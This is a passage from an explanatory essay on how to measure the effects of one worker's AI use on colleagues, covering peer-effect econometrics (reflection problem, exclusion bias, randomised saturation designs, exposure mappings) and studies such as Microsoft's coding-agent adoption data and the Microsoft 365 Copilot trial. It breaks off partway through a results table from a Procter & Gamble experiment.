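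The three explanations fit the data equally well but imply different results if the manager changes something. The table shows what would happen under each explanation if the manager gave everyone AI, or instead trained one member of a ten-person team, adding 5 units to that person's own output.

| Why output is higher in teams with more AI | Full-adoption effect per person | Rise in team average from training one member |
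|---|---|---|
| Teammates' access helps | 4 | 0.5 |
| Teammates' output helps | 4 | 1 |
| Easier projects | 2 | 0.5 |

A manager deciding whether to buy AI for everyone needs to rule out easier projects as the explanation, because they would halve the full-adoption effect from 4 to 2. The manager doesn't need to know whether access or output is responsible, because the effect is 4 in both cases.

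Manski used the term "reflection problem" for the difficulty of telling whether a group's average behaviour influences its members or merely reflects them. He compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell from the movements which one caused the other to move.

Researchers can learn more if they assume that one kind of influence doesn't exist. If c is zero in the example, then 2d/(1 − d) = 2, so d must be 0.5. Manski (1991) showed in the working-paper version of his article that, even then, the data have to vary in the right way. If a company gives AI to either everyone or no one on each team, A and S are always equal, and researchers can't separate the effect of a worker's own access from that of the team's. If every team has the same saturation, they can't see what happens when it changes. They need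 teams with different saturations, and both users and non-users within teams.

It also helps to assume that people respond to last month's average instead of this month's, or to the median instead of the mean. Cohen-Cole (2004) showed that the problem can also disappear when people respond to several groups, such as their own team and a neighbouring one. Manski objects that assumptions about timing or the median help only if researchers already know they are right. Researchers also have to know who belongs to the group, and the usual calculations will not reveal a mistake about this.

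### Why group averages predict too much

Suppose a researcher groups a company's engineers by birth month and regresses each engineer's output on the group's average output. The coefficient will be exactly 1 whether or not the engineers influence each other, because if the March group averages one unit more than the April group, its members must produce one unit more on average. This arithmetic result could be mistaken for a very strong peer effect. Manski wrote that a researcher who conjectures endogenous interactions within any group "cannot be proved wrong" by such data.

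The economist Joshua Angrist developed this into a broader critique in *The Perils of Peer Effects* (2014). An obvious repair is to leave each person out of the average and predict that person's output from the others' output alone. The coefficient then depends on the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between teams, not within them. With many teams of n people and an intraclass correlation of r, the coefficient is

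(n − 1)r ÷ [1 + (n − 2)r]

For teams of six with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, regressing each worker's output on their teammates' average output gives a coefficient of 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.56. The coefficient would be the same if differences between the teams' projects created the whole correlation, so it does not show that raising teammates' average output by one unit makes a worker produce 0.56 more.

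Angrist's critique also covers regressions on teammates' characteristics, such as how much they use AI. Suppose that each hour of AI use raises a worker's own output by one unit and doesn't affect anyone else's. The researcher has only self-reported hours, and half the variation in reports within a team is error. When we compare teammates, an extra reported hour therefore predicts only half a unit more output. In large teams the errors average out, so when we compare teams, an extra hour of average reported use predicts a full unit more output per worker. A regression that includes both a worker's own reported use and the team's average gives each a coefficient of 0.5, so half of AI's benefit wrongly appears to come from colleagues.

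The team average appears to influence individuals here because it helps to correct the errors in each person's report. More data would not fix this problem, nor would better controls for the kind of project. If teams formed purely by chance, their true averages would differ little, and Angrist warns that estimates based on such small differences have other biases.

Angrist finds studies most convincing when they change people's peers in a way that is unrelated to the people themselves. For example, a company could give AI to randomly chosen engineers and measure only colleagues whose own access stayed the same. Angrist concluded that such studies had mostly found little social influence of any importance. But many of them were about students, who can largely work independently. An engineer who has to review a colleague's AI-written code has much less choice about being affected.

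### Nobody is their own peer

Forming groups at random prevents people from sorting themselves into groups, but it introduces a small bias in the opposite direction. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2007) described this bias in *Peer Effects in the Workplace*, a study of professional golfers. Tournaments on the PGA Tour, the main American professional circuit, divide players into categories based on past success, then randomly assign them to groups of three within each category for the first two rounds.

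In their example, four people with abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are paired at random. The weakest person's partner has an ability of 2, 3 or 4, which averages 3. The strongest person's partner has an ability of 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2. Strong people therefore get slightly weaker partners on average, because they can't be their own partners.

This can mislead researchers checking whether groups are random. They usually test whether people's ability predicts their peers' ability, and expect a coefficient of zero if the groups are random. Guryan and colleagues simulated tournaments in which about 45 players were randomly assigned to groups of three, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. The coefficient averaged −0.046, and a test that should have wrongly rejected randomness 5% of the time did so more than 18% of the time. With about 450 players in each tournament, the error rate fell to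 5.4%.

The same thing would happen in a trial of AI. Suppose 10 of a company's 20 engineers have AI, and the company pairs all 20 at random. An engineer with AI has 9 chances in 19 of getting a partner with AI, and an engineer without it has 10 in 19. If AI helps only its user, engineers whose partners have AI will still produce slightly less on average than the others, because they are less likely to have it themselves. Researchers can adjust for each engineer's own access, but they can't adjust for skills they haven't measured.

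Guryan and colleagues control for the average ability of everyone who could have been a person's peer, excluding that person. This brought the error rate in their simulations back to about 5%. It works only if the pool of possible peers varies, as it does when different players enter different tournaments. Caeyers and Fafchamps (2016), in *Exclusion Bias in the Estimation of Peer Effects*, derived formulas for this bias combined with the reflection problem. Their method can estimate endogenous and contextual influences together, but only by restricting how much people's shared circumstances can matter.

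With the correction in place, Guryan and colleagues found no sign that better playing partners improved a golfer's score. They could rule out that partners who were one stroke better improved it by more than 0.045 strokes. By contrast, a study of supermarket cashiers that they discuss found that when co-workers were 10% more productive, a cashier's effort rose by 1.7%. Guryan and colleagues suggest that golfers may ignore their partners because so much money is at stake, or because people who are easily distracted don't reach the top. Either explanation could apply to other elite professionals. But golfers don't review or build on each other's work, so we can learn little from this result about colleagues who do.

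Groups formed at random can also come to share circumstances afterward. Guryan and colleagues cite research on students at Dartmouth College, who were assigned roommates at random within broad types. When a roommate's grade average was one point higher, a student's own was 0.12 points higher. The difference fell to 0.068 points in comparisons within the same dormitory, which suggests that dormitory life accounted for part of the similarity. Similarly, a company could form teams at random and still see teammates' output rise together because one team got a better manager.

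### Coding agents at Microsoft

This affects how we should read the largest study so far of how AI tools spread among colleagues. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used records on tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers. A command-line coding agent is an AI program that carries out programming tasks, partly on its own, in response to typed instructions. Microsoft's engineers had two, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The analysis of who adopted the tools covers only Copilot CLI, and leaves out engineers who had access to Claude Code or had already used Copilot CLI before 5 January 2026.

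Each week from then until 29 April, Murphy-Hill and colleagues recorded which of the engineers who had never used Copilot CLI tried it. They compared this with how many of each engineer's colleagues had used it in the previous 14 days. "Reviewer peers" were people with whom the engineer had exchanged at least three code reviews before the study began. "Skip-level peers" were people who reported up to the same manager's manager.

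The model controls for seniority, years at Microsoft, earlier pull requests and earlier use of GitHub Copilot in code editors. It also compares engineers within the same week and broad division, so neither a company-wide surge of interest nor a lasting difference between divisions can explain the results.

| Colleagues using Copilot CLI | Change in odds of trying it | Change in odds of continuing |
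|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of skip-level peers | +216% | +66% |
| At least a quarter of reviewer peers | +54% | similar to trying it |
| Direct manager | +82% | +22% |

Each row compares against engineers who had no such colleagues using the tool. "Continuing" means using the tool on at least 5 of the first 14 days.

An increase of 216% makes the odds 3.16 times as high, but the probability rises by a smaller factor. If 2% of engineers without such peers tried the tool in a given week, the figure would imply about 6% among otherwise similar engineers with many such peers. If 20% tried it, the figure would imply about 44%.

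Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate peer influence from the tendency of similar engineers to cluster. Their controls for earlier behaviour help, but the model doesn't compare engineers within the same small group, and groups in one broad division can do very different work.

Measuring peers' use before the engineer's first use doesn't remove the problem either. For example, a division might have two large groups of engineers who don't influence each other at all. Copilot CLI suits the first group's work better, so each week 3.1% of those who haven't tried it do so, compared with 1% in the second group. After ten weeks, 27% of the first group and 10% of the second have tried the tool. In the eleventh week, the odds of first use are still about 217% higher in the first group, so it looks as if the many earlier users are persuading their colleagues. The example is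 simpler than Microsoft's comparison, which was with engineers who had no skip-level peers using the tool, but it shows that earlier use by peers can predict an engineer's first use without causing it.

An event that affects only one group could also make teammates appear to influence each other. If a senior manager arranges a demonstration for the group, some engineers may try the tool that afternoon and others the following week. The early users then appear to have influenced the later ones, though both were responding to the demonstration. The study's weekly comparisons remove the effects of events that reach the whole company, but not the effects of a demonstration for one group.

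Skip-level peers, many of whom an engineer hardly knows, predict first use better than the people who review the engineer's code. An event or instruction that reaches everyone under one senior manager would explain this. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) instead suggests that engineers treat widespread use as a sign of what the organisation values. Either way, the two figures are hard to compare, because an engineer with three reviewer peers reaches the top band as soon as one of them uses the tool, whereas an engineer with 40 skip-level peers needs ten users.

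There is still a good case that colleagues influenced some of these engineers. The engineers had not yet used Copilot CLI, so their own use can't have prompted their peers to start. Use by each of three kinds of colleague predicted first use, even in a model that included all three. If first use is uncommon in any one week, an unmeasured difference between engineers could fully explain a tripling of the odds only if it at least tripled them itself. Heavy earlier use of GitHub Copilot, probably the best available measure of enthusiasm for AI, raised the odds by only 83%.

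Adoption by skip-level peers was a much better predictor of who tried the tool than of who kept using it, which is also some evidence of influence. If groups adopted the tool mainly because it suited their work, we would expect it to predict both about equally well. The difference makes sense if people are curious about what their colleagues are doing, but a demonstration or a manager's instruction would also get many people to try a tool that they later dropped.

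Some influence is therefore likely, but 216% is not an estimate of its size. Murphy-Hill and colleagues advise companies to introduce these tools mainly by having peers use them visibly. That may be sensible, but a manager who persuades a quarter of a group to use an agent shouldn't expect to triple everyone else's odds of trying it.

Even a reliable estimate of influence would not show why people follow their colleagues. Manski distinguishes imitating people to be like them from imitating them because they seem to know something useful. Information about how well a tool works could change the second kind of imitation but should not affect the first. People may also follow colleagues out of fear. The psychologist Cat Hicks told LeadDev that adoption figures look identical in the short term whether engineers are excited by what colleagues are doing or worried about looking foolish and angering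 the boss. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say that the association with managers' use could reflect explicit or implicit directives, although LeadDev's headline contrasts peer pressure with mandates.

If AI use spreads between colleagues, AI's effect on output also becomes harder to measure. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that early adopters of either agent completed 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. They predicted the adopters' output without agents from the output of engineers who never used one. When they pretended that the agents had arrived in October 2025, the same method gave −1.1%, close to the correct answer of zero. But this check couldn't detect spillovers, because the agents weren't yet in wide use. The 24% could therefore be too high or too low if the adopters' use of agents affected non-users' output.

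Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's output in different weeks, as Heilman and colleagues did for GitHub Copilot. Engineers completed 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one. But an engineer may use agents most in the same weeks that their teammates do. Some of the 50% increase could then come from teammates whose own agents helped them approve the engineer's code sooner.

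## Which study designs reveal how one person's AI use affects colleagues?

Microsoft's engineers chose when to start using coding agents. Researchers can measure how one person's AI use affects colleagues more reliably if they assign access at random, or find a natural experiment in which access varied by chance. These methods come mostly from studies of vaccines, schools, shops and laboratories.

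### Randomising teams, then people

A vaccine can protect unvaccinated people because their vaccinated neighbours stop passing on the disease. A trial that only compares vaccinated people with their unvaccinated neighbours misses this benefit. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) showed that researchers can measure it by randomising twice, first to set the share of each community to vaccinate and then to choose who in that community gets the vaccine. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that this method requires spillovers to stay within each community.

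In *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017) connected this design to the regressions economists use and worked out what different versions of it can measure. In a study of AI, the groups would be teams. Suppose a company has 90 teams of ten. It gives AI to nobody in 30 of them, to five randomly chosen members in another 30, and to everyone in the last 30. The table shows the average weekly output per person.

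| Saturation | People with AI | People without AI | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 25 | 18 | 21.5 |
| 100% | 23 | – | 23 |

Each effect comes from a different comparison:

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect at 50% saturation | People with and without AI in half-access teams | 25 − 18 = 7 |
| Spillover effect on people without AI | People without AI in half-access teams and in no-access teams | 18 − 20 = −2 |
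| Spillover effect on people with AI | People with AI in full-access teams and in half-access teams | 23 − 25 = −2 |
| Full-adoption effect | Full-access teams and no-access teams | 23 − 20 = 3 |

The first three effects add up to the fourth, a net gain of 3 units. A person in a team without AI loses 2 units when half the team gets it, gains 7 after getting it too, and loses 2 more when the rest of the team gets it.

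If the company had instead given AI to half the members of every team, it would have found only the estimate of 7, more than twice the full-adoption effect of 3. If it had compared only teams with 0% and 100% adoption, it would have found the effect of 3, but not that people with AI were making their colleagues less productive. Baird and colleagues point out that neither of these simpler designs can detect spillovers.

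The direct effect in the table also includes the effect of a slight difference in how many colleagues have AI. In a ten-person team with five licences, a person with AI has four colleagues with it, while a person without AI has five. A company can fix this by also giving some ten-person teams four licences. It can then compare people with AI in the five-licence teams to people without it in the four-licence teams, because both groups have four colleagues with AI.

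Similar terms can refer to different effects. Hudgens and Halloran's "total effect" compares a person who has AI in a half-access team with a person in a team without AI, which here gives 25 − 20 = 5. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial that randomised Honduran villages to a "dosage" and then households within them, uses the term the same way. Baird and colleagues' "Total Causal Effect" compares the average for everyone in the half-access team with the team without AI, which gives 21.5 − 20 = 1.5.

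The direct effect can be a very poor guide to what a programme achieves, as Baird and colleagues illustrate with two stylised cases. Where intestinal worms are common, people treated for them soon catch them again, so they are little better off than their untreated neighbours, whatever share of the community is treated. Yet treating nearly everyone works. Job training can have the opposite problem. If the number of jobs is fixed, trainees take jobs that others would have got, so the direct effect is positive although the community gains nothing. An AI tool that keeps a team's shared documentation up to date could resemble the worm treatment, since everyone reads the documentation no matter whose assistant wrote it. A tool that improves grant applications could resemble the job training if the funder has a fixed budget.

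If engineers in the no-access teams review code from the full-access teams, AI use affects their work too, so the company can't observe how teams work without AI. It could randomise whole departments instead, but it would have fewer groups to compare.

Researchers can measure effects on colleagues even if it matters which members have AI. Baird and colleagues assume that the average outcome depends only on a person's own access and the team's saturation (the share of members with access), and random assignment averages over the possible choices of members. The result therefore applies to licences handed out at random. A company that gives its first five licences to its most senior people may see a different result.

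Spillovers may also average zero even when their effects on individuals are large. Junior staff might get quicker answers from colleagues with AI while a senior reviewer loses a day a week to checking. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) develops separate tests for whether spillovers are zero for every person, whether they stay below a chosen limit for every person, and whether they average zero.

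The choice of saturations limits what a trial can show. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) uses the example of a cash-transfer trial by Egger and colleagues, in which the share of people receiving money varied between one-third and two-thirds across groups of villages. An AI trial with the same saturations would show the effect of expanding access from one-third of a team to two-thirds. To estimate the effect of full adoption, researchers would have to extrapolate down to no access and up to full access, and they would miss any gain that appears only when the whole team can abandon an old procedure.

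### Specifying whose access matters

Many experts don't work in self-contained teams. An engineer's code may go to a reviewer in another department, and a scientist may rely on a statistician who serves six laboratories. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) handles such cases with an exposure mapping, a rule that assigns each person to a category based on who in the study has AI and on that person's connections. For example, the rule might classify engineers by whether they have AI and whether at least one of their regular reviewers does. Each engineer then has four potential outcomes, however many people are in the study.

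Aronow and Samii applied the method to an anti-conflict programme in middle schools. Some schools were randomly selected to host it, and some of their students were randomly selected to take part directly. They then used the students' social networks to identify which of the others had a friend in the programme.

Even when a lottery assigns AI licences, engineers who have a reviewer with AI may not be comparable to those who don't, because engineers with more reviewers are more likely to have one with AI. Suppose half of a company's engineers have one reviewer and produce 10 units of work each, while the other half have three reviewers and produce 14, perhaps because they are more senior. A coin flip decides whether each reviewer gets AI, and reviewers' access has no effect on anyone's output. The chance of having at least one reviewer with AI is 1 in 2 for an engineer with one reviewer and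 7 in 8 for an engineer with three. The engineers who have a reviewer with AI therefore include a larger share of those with three reviewers, and they average 12.5 units against 10.8 for the rest. Someone comparing the two groups would estimate a spillover of 1.7 units when the true effect is zero.

Aronow and Samii correct this by weighting each person by one divided by the chance of ending up in their category. Researchers know these chances exactly because they designed the lottery. In the example, both averages become 12 and the false spillover disappears. Engineers with no reviewers have no chance of being in the "reviewer with AI" category, so researchers must leave them out.

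Aronow and Samii's main results require the mapping to be correct, which means that if two ways of handing out licences put an engineer in the same category, the engineer's output must be the same under both. This is a strong condition because, under the rule above, the engineer's output must not depend on whether one reviewer has AI or all three do, or on whether the person who tests the code has it.

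Fredrik Sävje argues in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) that researchers can use an exposure mapping to define the effect they want to estimate without assuming that the mapping captures all the interference. The estimate can still be a meaningful average, but it may depend on how many licences they hand out. Suppose each engineer has two reviewers, and each reviewer with AI adds 1 unit to the engineer's output. The researchers record only whether at least one reviewer has AI. If half of all reviewers get licences, engineers with at least one such reviewer have 1.33 on average, so the estimated effect is 1.33 units. If 90% get licences, the estimate is 1.82 units, and each estimate is correct only for its own trial.

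Leaving a whole group of colleagues, such as testers, out of the categories causes a different error. If testers' access to AI also matters but is randomized separately, testers with AI will be equally common in every category, and the estimated effect of reviewers' access will be correct. But engineers in the "no AI" category will often have testers who use it, so they don't show what work would be like if nobody had AI. If licences are instead given out by department, reviewers and testers will tend to get them together, and the estimated effect of reviewers' access will include the effect of testers' access.

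An experiment's data can reveal a wrong mapping only to a limited extent. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (2026) proves that no test can reliably establish from the experiment's data alone whether such a mapping is correct. *Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) offers tests for choosing among a fixed list of candidate mappings. These tests may favour "reviewers matter" over "everyone in the department matters", but they can't show that the right mapping was on the list. Researchers who want to use a mapping in an expert team should therefore find out who depends on whom before they hand out any licences.

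Even a correct exposure mapping doesn't show why colleagues' access to AI matters. Aronow and Samii note that the estimated effect combines the effect of colleagues having the treatment with the effect of any resulting change in their behavior.

### Colleagues of colleagues

Separating those two effects requires solving the reflection problem, and one way to do that is to use partly overlapping networks. Yann Bramoullé, Habiba Djebbari and Bernard Fortin described the method in *Identification of Peer Effects through Social Networks* (2009) and applied it to the recreational activities of American secondary-school students and their friends.

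Suppose Ana works with Ben, and Ben works with Chloe, but Ana and Chloe never deal with each other. Chloe's AI access can then affect Ana's output only by changing what Ben does. This means it can serve as an instrument, which is something that changes Ben's output and affects Ana's only through that change. If giving Chloe a licence raises Ben's output by 2 units and Ana's by 0.6, each extra unit from Ben adds 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3 units to Ana's output. The same calculation converts the effect of an offer into the effect of use. It works even if Ana's progress in turn speeds Ben up, because the 2 units already include that feedback.

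The method fails in a team where everyone works with everyone else, because every colleague's colleague is then also a direct colleague. It suits organisations where people work on several projects or review code across teams.

Bramoullé and colleagues had to rely on students' existing characteristics, such as family background. But friends are often alike to begin with, so a friend's friend may resemble the student too. Companies can avoid this problem by choosing at random which employees get AI.

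Assigning licences at random doesn't help if the researchers' record of who works with whom is incomplete. If Chloe also posts useful prompts in a channel that Ana reads, and this accounts for 0.2 of Ana's 0.6 units, Ben's true influence is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2 per unit rather than 0.3. Researchers also have to measure whichever aspect of Ben's work affects Ana. Chloe's assistant might make Ben's work harder for Ana to check, which would lower Ana's output even if the amount Ben produced stayed the same.

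### Changes in who is present

Colleagues sometimes come and go for reasons unrelated to how well everyone else is doing. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti used such changes in *Peers at Work* (2009), the study of supermarket cashiers that Guryan and colleagues compared with their own results on golfers. Electronic tills recorded how fast each cashier scanned items, and the mix of cashiers changed as shifts started and ended, so Mas and Moretti could compare the same cashier's speed alongside faster and slower co-workers.

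Cashiers sped up when a fast co-worker arrived, but only if that co-worker could see them. Being able to see the fast co-worker was not enough. This suggests that cashiers were responding to social pressure rather than learning or imitating, which would require watching the co-worker. The shop's layout helped to distinguish these explanations, which a simple comparison of shifts could not do.

The method works only if the timing of workers' arrivals is unrelated to other causes of speed. If managers schedule the fastest people for the busiest hours, colleagues will scan faster when those people are present, even if the fast workers have no influence on them.

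*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The deaths had to be unexpected because collaborators might drift away from a scientist who has been ill for years. The losses were mainly among co-authors who worked on similar ideas, and depended less on whether they had worked nearby. This suggests the co-authors had lost a source of ideas that practical help from other people did not replace.

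A study of AI could use hospital shifts or on-call rotas in the same way, but it would measure the combined effect of working with a particular colleague and that colleague's use of AI. Suppose a ward's other doctors handle 10 cases a shift without Dr Osei and 12 when Osei is there with an AI assistant. The gain of 2 cases combines the effects of Osei and the assistant. If Osei's presence already added 1.5 cases before the assistant was introduced, AI accounts for only 0.5, provided nothing else changed. Similarly, when a team's heaviest AI user leaves, the effect is hard to interpret because the team also loses everything else that person knew.

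A better design would use an event that removes the AI but not the person. *Experimenting with Networks* (2025) describes a study in which Aral and Nicolaides used random variation in the weather to vary how much people's friends exercised, then looked at how the people responded. An outage that cuts off AI in one office could serve the same purpose if researchers measured colleagues in another office who still had access. They would need to check that the outage didn't also take down email or shared files, which would slow colleagues for reasons unrelated to AI. *Experimenting with Networks* warns that such doubts become more serious when researchers don't control the randomisation.

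### The Microsoft 365 Copilot trial

Even a large trial may reveal little about how one person's AI use affects colleagues if it doesn't randomly vary the colleagues' access. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot (not GitHub Copilot), an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. It could summarise email threads, draft replies and answer questions about what people had said in a meeting. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, but the team reports having had full discretion over the results.

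Each firm could buy up to 300 licences. It agreed to assign at least 50 of them by lottery among workers it had recruited, and to keep that assignment for six months. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on email, in meetings and on documents. It didn't record the content, so the trial measures how people worked but not how much they achieved.

Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email (the intention-to-treat effect), down from an average of 11.7. Dillon and colleagues estimate that regular users, who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, saved 3.6 hours, or 31% (the local average treatment effect). The ratio of the two effects implies that access turned about 36% of workers into regular users.

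The 3.6-hour estimate may be too high, because the calculation assigns the entire saving to regular users. More than 90% of workers with access used Copilot at least once, and many of them must have used it in fewer than half the weeks. Suppose access turns 36 of 100 workers into regular users who save 3 hours each and 40 into occasional users who save half an hour each. The average saving is 1.28 hours per worker, and dividing by 0.36 gives 3.6 hours, although regular users save only 3.

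Time in meetings did not change significantly. The estimated effect of access is an extra 0.08 hours a week (standard error 0.046), so the data are compatible with anything from no change to about ten extra minutes, and they almost rule out a reduction. People also didn't reply to noticeably more email threads or finish significantly more documents overall.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers could change how they handled their own inboxes, but needed colleagues' agreement to change meetings. Another explanation they mention is that AI may make meetings more useful, leading people to hold more of them, which could cancel out any time saved. They favour the first explanation partly because the types of meetings people attended barely changed. It fits less well with the results for documents. Those with several contributors took about 42 fewer hours from first edit to completion, down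 from an average of 288, while those with one author were no faster. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have helped people keep up with colleagues' edits, which a worker can do alone.

If coordination was the obstacle, Copilot should have had a larger effect on people whose colleagues had it too. To test this, Dillon and colleagues scored each pair of workers by their shared meetings, calls, emails, chats and documents. For each worker, they counted up to 15 people with scores well above the firm's average as close coworkers, and the average worker had seven. They split the participants at the median share of close coworkers with a licence, which was only 11.9%.

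| Effect of a worker's own access | Below-median share of coworkers with Copilot | Above-median share |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly email time | −1.2 hours | −1.4 hours |
| Weekly meeting time | +0.13 hours | +0.03 hours |
| Time to complete a shared document | −18 hours | −54 hours |

None of the differences between the two groups is statistically significant, but this isn't evidence that colleagues' access makes no difference, because the estimates for shared documents are very imprecise. Treating the two estimates as independent, Copilot could have saved the above-median group anywhere from 23 hours less to about 96 hours more per document than the other group.

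The lottery makes the comparison fair within each column but not between columns, because firms decided how to distribute many of the other licences. Before the trial, workers in the above-median group spent 5.8 hours a week in Teams meetings, compared with 4.6 in the other group, so the two groups may have had different kinds of jobs.

The split also shows only whether colleagues' access changes the effect of a worker's own access, so it can miss even large spillovers. For example, workers with few Copilot-using colleagues might produce 10 units without access themselves and 11 with it, while workers with many such colleagues produce 13 and 14. Colleagues' access adds 3 units for everyone, but a table like the one above would show no difference between the groups, because the effect of a worker's own access is 1 unit in both.

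The trial also cannot show what happens when everyone has Copilot. In the above-median group, an average of only 37% of a worker's close coworkers had a licence, and many workers had just one close coworker with a licence. No part of the trial resembled a team that could, for example, stop taking minutes because every member could ask an assistant what had happened. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have been unable to detect team-level effects.

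The trial's data may still contain useful random variation. Two workers at the same firm might each have four close coworkers in the trial. If three of one worker's coworkers get licences and only one of the other's does, the difference is due to chance. With enough such workers, researchers could compare them using Aronow and Samii's weights to test whether a colleague's licence changes the working day of somebody who doesn't have one. The published split does not test this.

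Colleagues' access to Copilot also barely predicted how often people used it. Moving from no coworkers with licences to the median share predicted an increase of only 0.65 percentage points in the share of weeks with any use. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, by contrast, found that peers' use strongly predicted whether Microsoft engineers tried a coding agent. But coworkers can have licences without visibly using the tool, and the workers in this trial already had it themselves. Use varied much more by firm, from an average of 6% of weeks at one to 75% at another.

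### When the outcome is a tie between two people

Some experiments measure changes in the connections between colleagues. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month trial with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some employees used an AI assistant with access to the firm's knowledge, and others worked as usual. According to *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, a summary in the management journal HCL Review, employees with the assistant gained an average of 7.8 collaboration ties, compared with 1.1 in the control group, and 5.2 ties for sharing knowledge, compared with 0.8.

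The interpretation depends on whether the firm randomised teams or individuals, and the published abstracts differ on this. The first version refers to "randomly assigning 42 teams" to use the assistant or not. The revised version, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, has "randomly assigning members of 42 teams", which could mean either that individuals were assigned separately or that all members of a team received the same assignment. Team-level randomisation is more likely because the first wording is explicit.

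If the firm randomised teams, everyone in a team had the same access to AI, so only ties between teams could link a person with AI to a person without it. If it randomised individuals, such mixed ties would have been common within teams too. Randomising teams would also have meant assigning only 42 units rather than 316, making chance imbalances between the groups more likely.

Ties between people with and without AI can distort a trial's estimate because each tie counts for both people. Suppose ten employees have AI and ten don't, and AI leads each person who has it to start two new ties. If all 20 ties are with people who lack AI, both groups gain an average of two ties and the trial finds no effect. If all 20 are with other AI users, each tie counts twice within the AI group. That group gains an average of four ties and the control group gains none, so the estimated effect is four. The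 estimate therefore depends on whom AI users contact. If all 20 employees had AI and behaved the same way, they would start 40 ties and gain an average of four each.

The control group in such a trial doesn't show what the firm would look like without AI. Its members may gain ties because colleagues with AI seek them out, or lose ties because those colleagues have limited time and may prefer to work with each other. If they lose ties, the gap between the groups would exaggerate how much AI increased collaboration across the firm.

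If the two groups were about the same size, each new mixed tie, between someone with the assistant and someone without it, would have raised both groups' averages equally. The control group gained only 1.1 collaboration ties on average, so mixed ties can explain only about 1.1 of the AI group's 7.8, unless people in the control group also lost ties with each other. Most of the new ties were therefore probably among people with the assistant. Mixed ties are thus less likely to have hidden a large part of the effect, but the figures don't show whether people with AI were neglecting their other colleagues.

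Researchers could learn more by measuring contact between pairs of people instead of counting each person's ties. They would compare pairs in which both people, one person, or neither has AI, and include some teams without AI. If pairs without AI in mixed teams have less contact than pairs in AI-free teams, new collaboration with AI users has partly displaced collaboration between colleagues without AI.

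The trial also measured how many projects people worked on, which rose most among sales staff. The control group may have been affected here too. If the firm had a limited supply of projects, sales staff with AI could have taken on work that would otherwise have gone to colleagues without it, much as trainees can take jobs from other applicants when the number of jobs is fixed.

Exposure mappings and network instruments become harder to use if AI changes who works with whom. A map of connections drawn before the trial won't include the new ties. If researchers redraw the map afterwards, they will be grouping people by something AI has already changed, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. They can still use the earlier map to estimate the effect of giving AI to someone's original colleagues, including any effect through new contacts those colleagues make.

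## How can AI's effect be separated from the effect of who is on the team?

Teams that use AI often have different members from teams that don't, and a study can mistake the effect of those members for an effect of AI. To keep the two apart, we can write a team's output as a sum:

Y = C + F + A(β + G) + e

C is the total of what the members contribute as individuals, whoever they work with. F is how well they fit each other. It is positive if they produce more together than their individual contributions would suggest, and negative if they produce less. A is 1 if the team has AI and 0 if it doesn't. AI adds β units to the average team's output, and G is how much more or less it adds to this team's output because of who is on it. e is everything else that affects output, including luck. AI's effect on a particular team is β + G, which combines the direct and spillover effects on all its members.

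Suppose a company has 20 two-person teams. Each of the 40 engineers contributes 10 units a month, but ten teams are well matched (F = 2) and ten are badly matched (F = −2). AI adds 2 units to any team's output. Eight well-matched teams and two badly matched teams ask for AI and get it. The teams with AI then average 23.2 units and the others 18.8. AI accounts for 2 units of the 4.4-unit gap, and better matching accounts for the other 2.4. Adjusting for each engineer's skill would not help, because all 40 are equally skilled. Comparing each team with its own earlier output would help, but this isn't possible for new teams.

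The problem gets worse if AI also helps well-matched teams more. If it adds 3 units to those teams and 1 to the others, the gap grows to 5 units. A researcher who correctly removed the 2.4 units due to matching would find that AI adds 2.6 units on average to the teams that have it. But giving it to the remaining teams would add only 1.4 units on average, because most of them are badly matched.

If the company had instead used a lottery to decide which teams got AI, the difference would have been close to β, which is 2. But the lottery alone would not show how AI affects teams that the company hasn't formed yet. To measure that effect, researchers need to vary who works together as well as who has AI.

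### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. Their analysis covers 791 people from research and development (R&D) and commercial roles, who took part in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. Each person or pair developed a proposal for a real problem in their own business unit, such as a new product or its packaging. The AI was a chat assistant built on GPT-4, and people who had it also got an hour's training. Experts scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

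The table gives quality in standard deviations, relative to people working alone without AI. The 95% intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Who wrote the proposal | Number of proposals | Quality | 95% interval | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | – | 5.8% |
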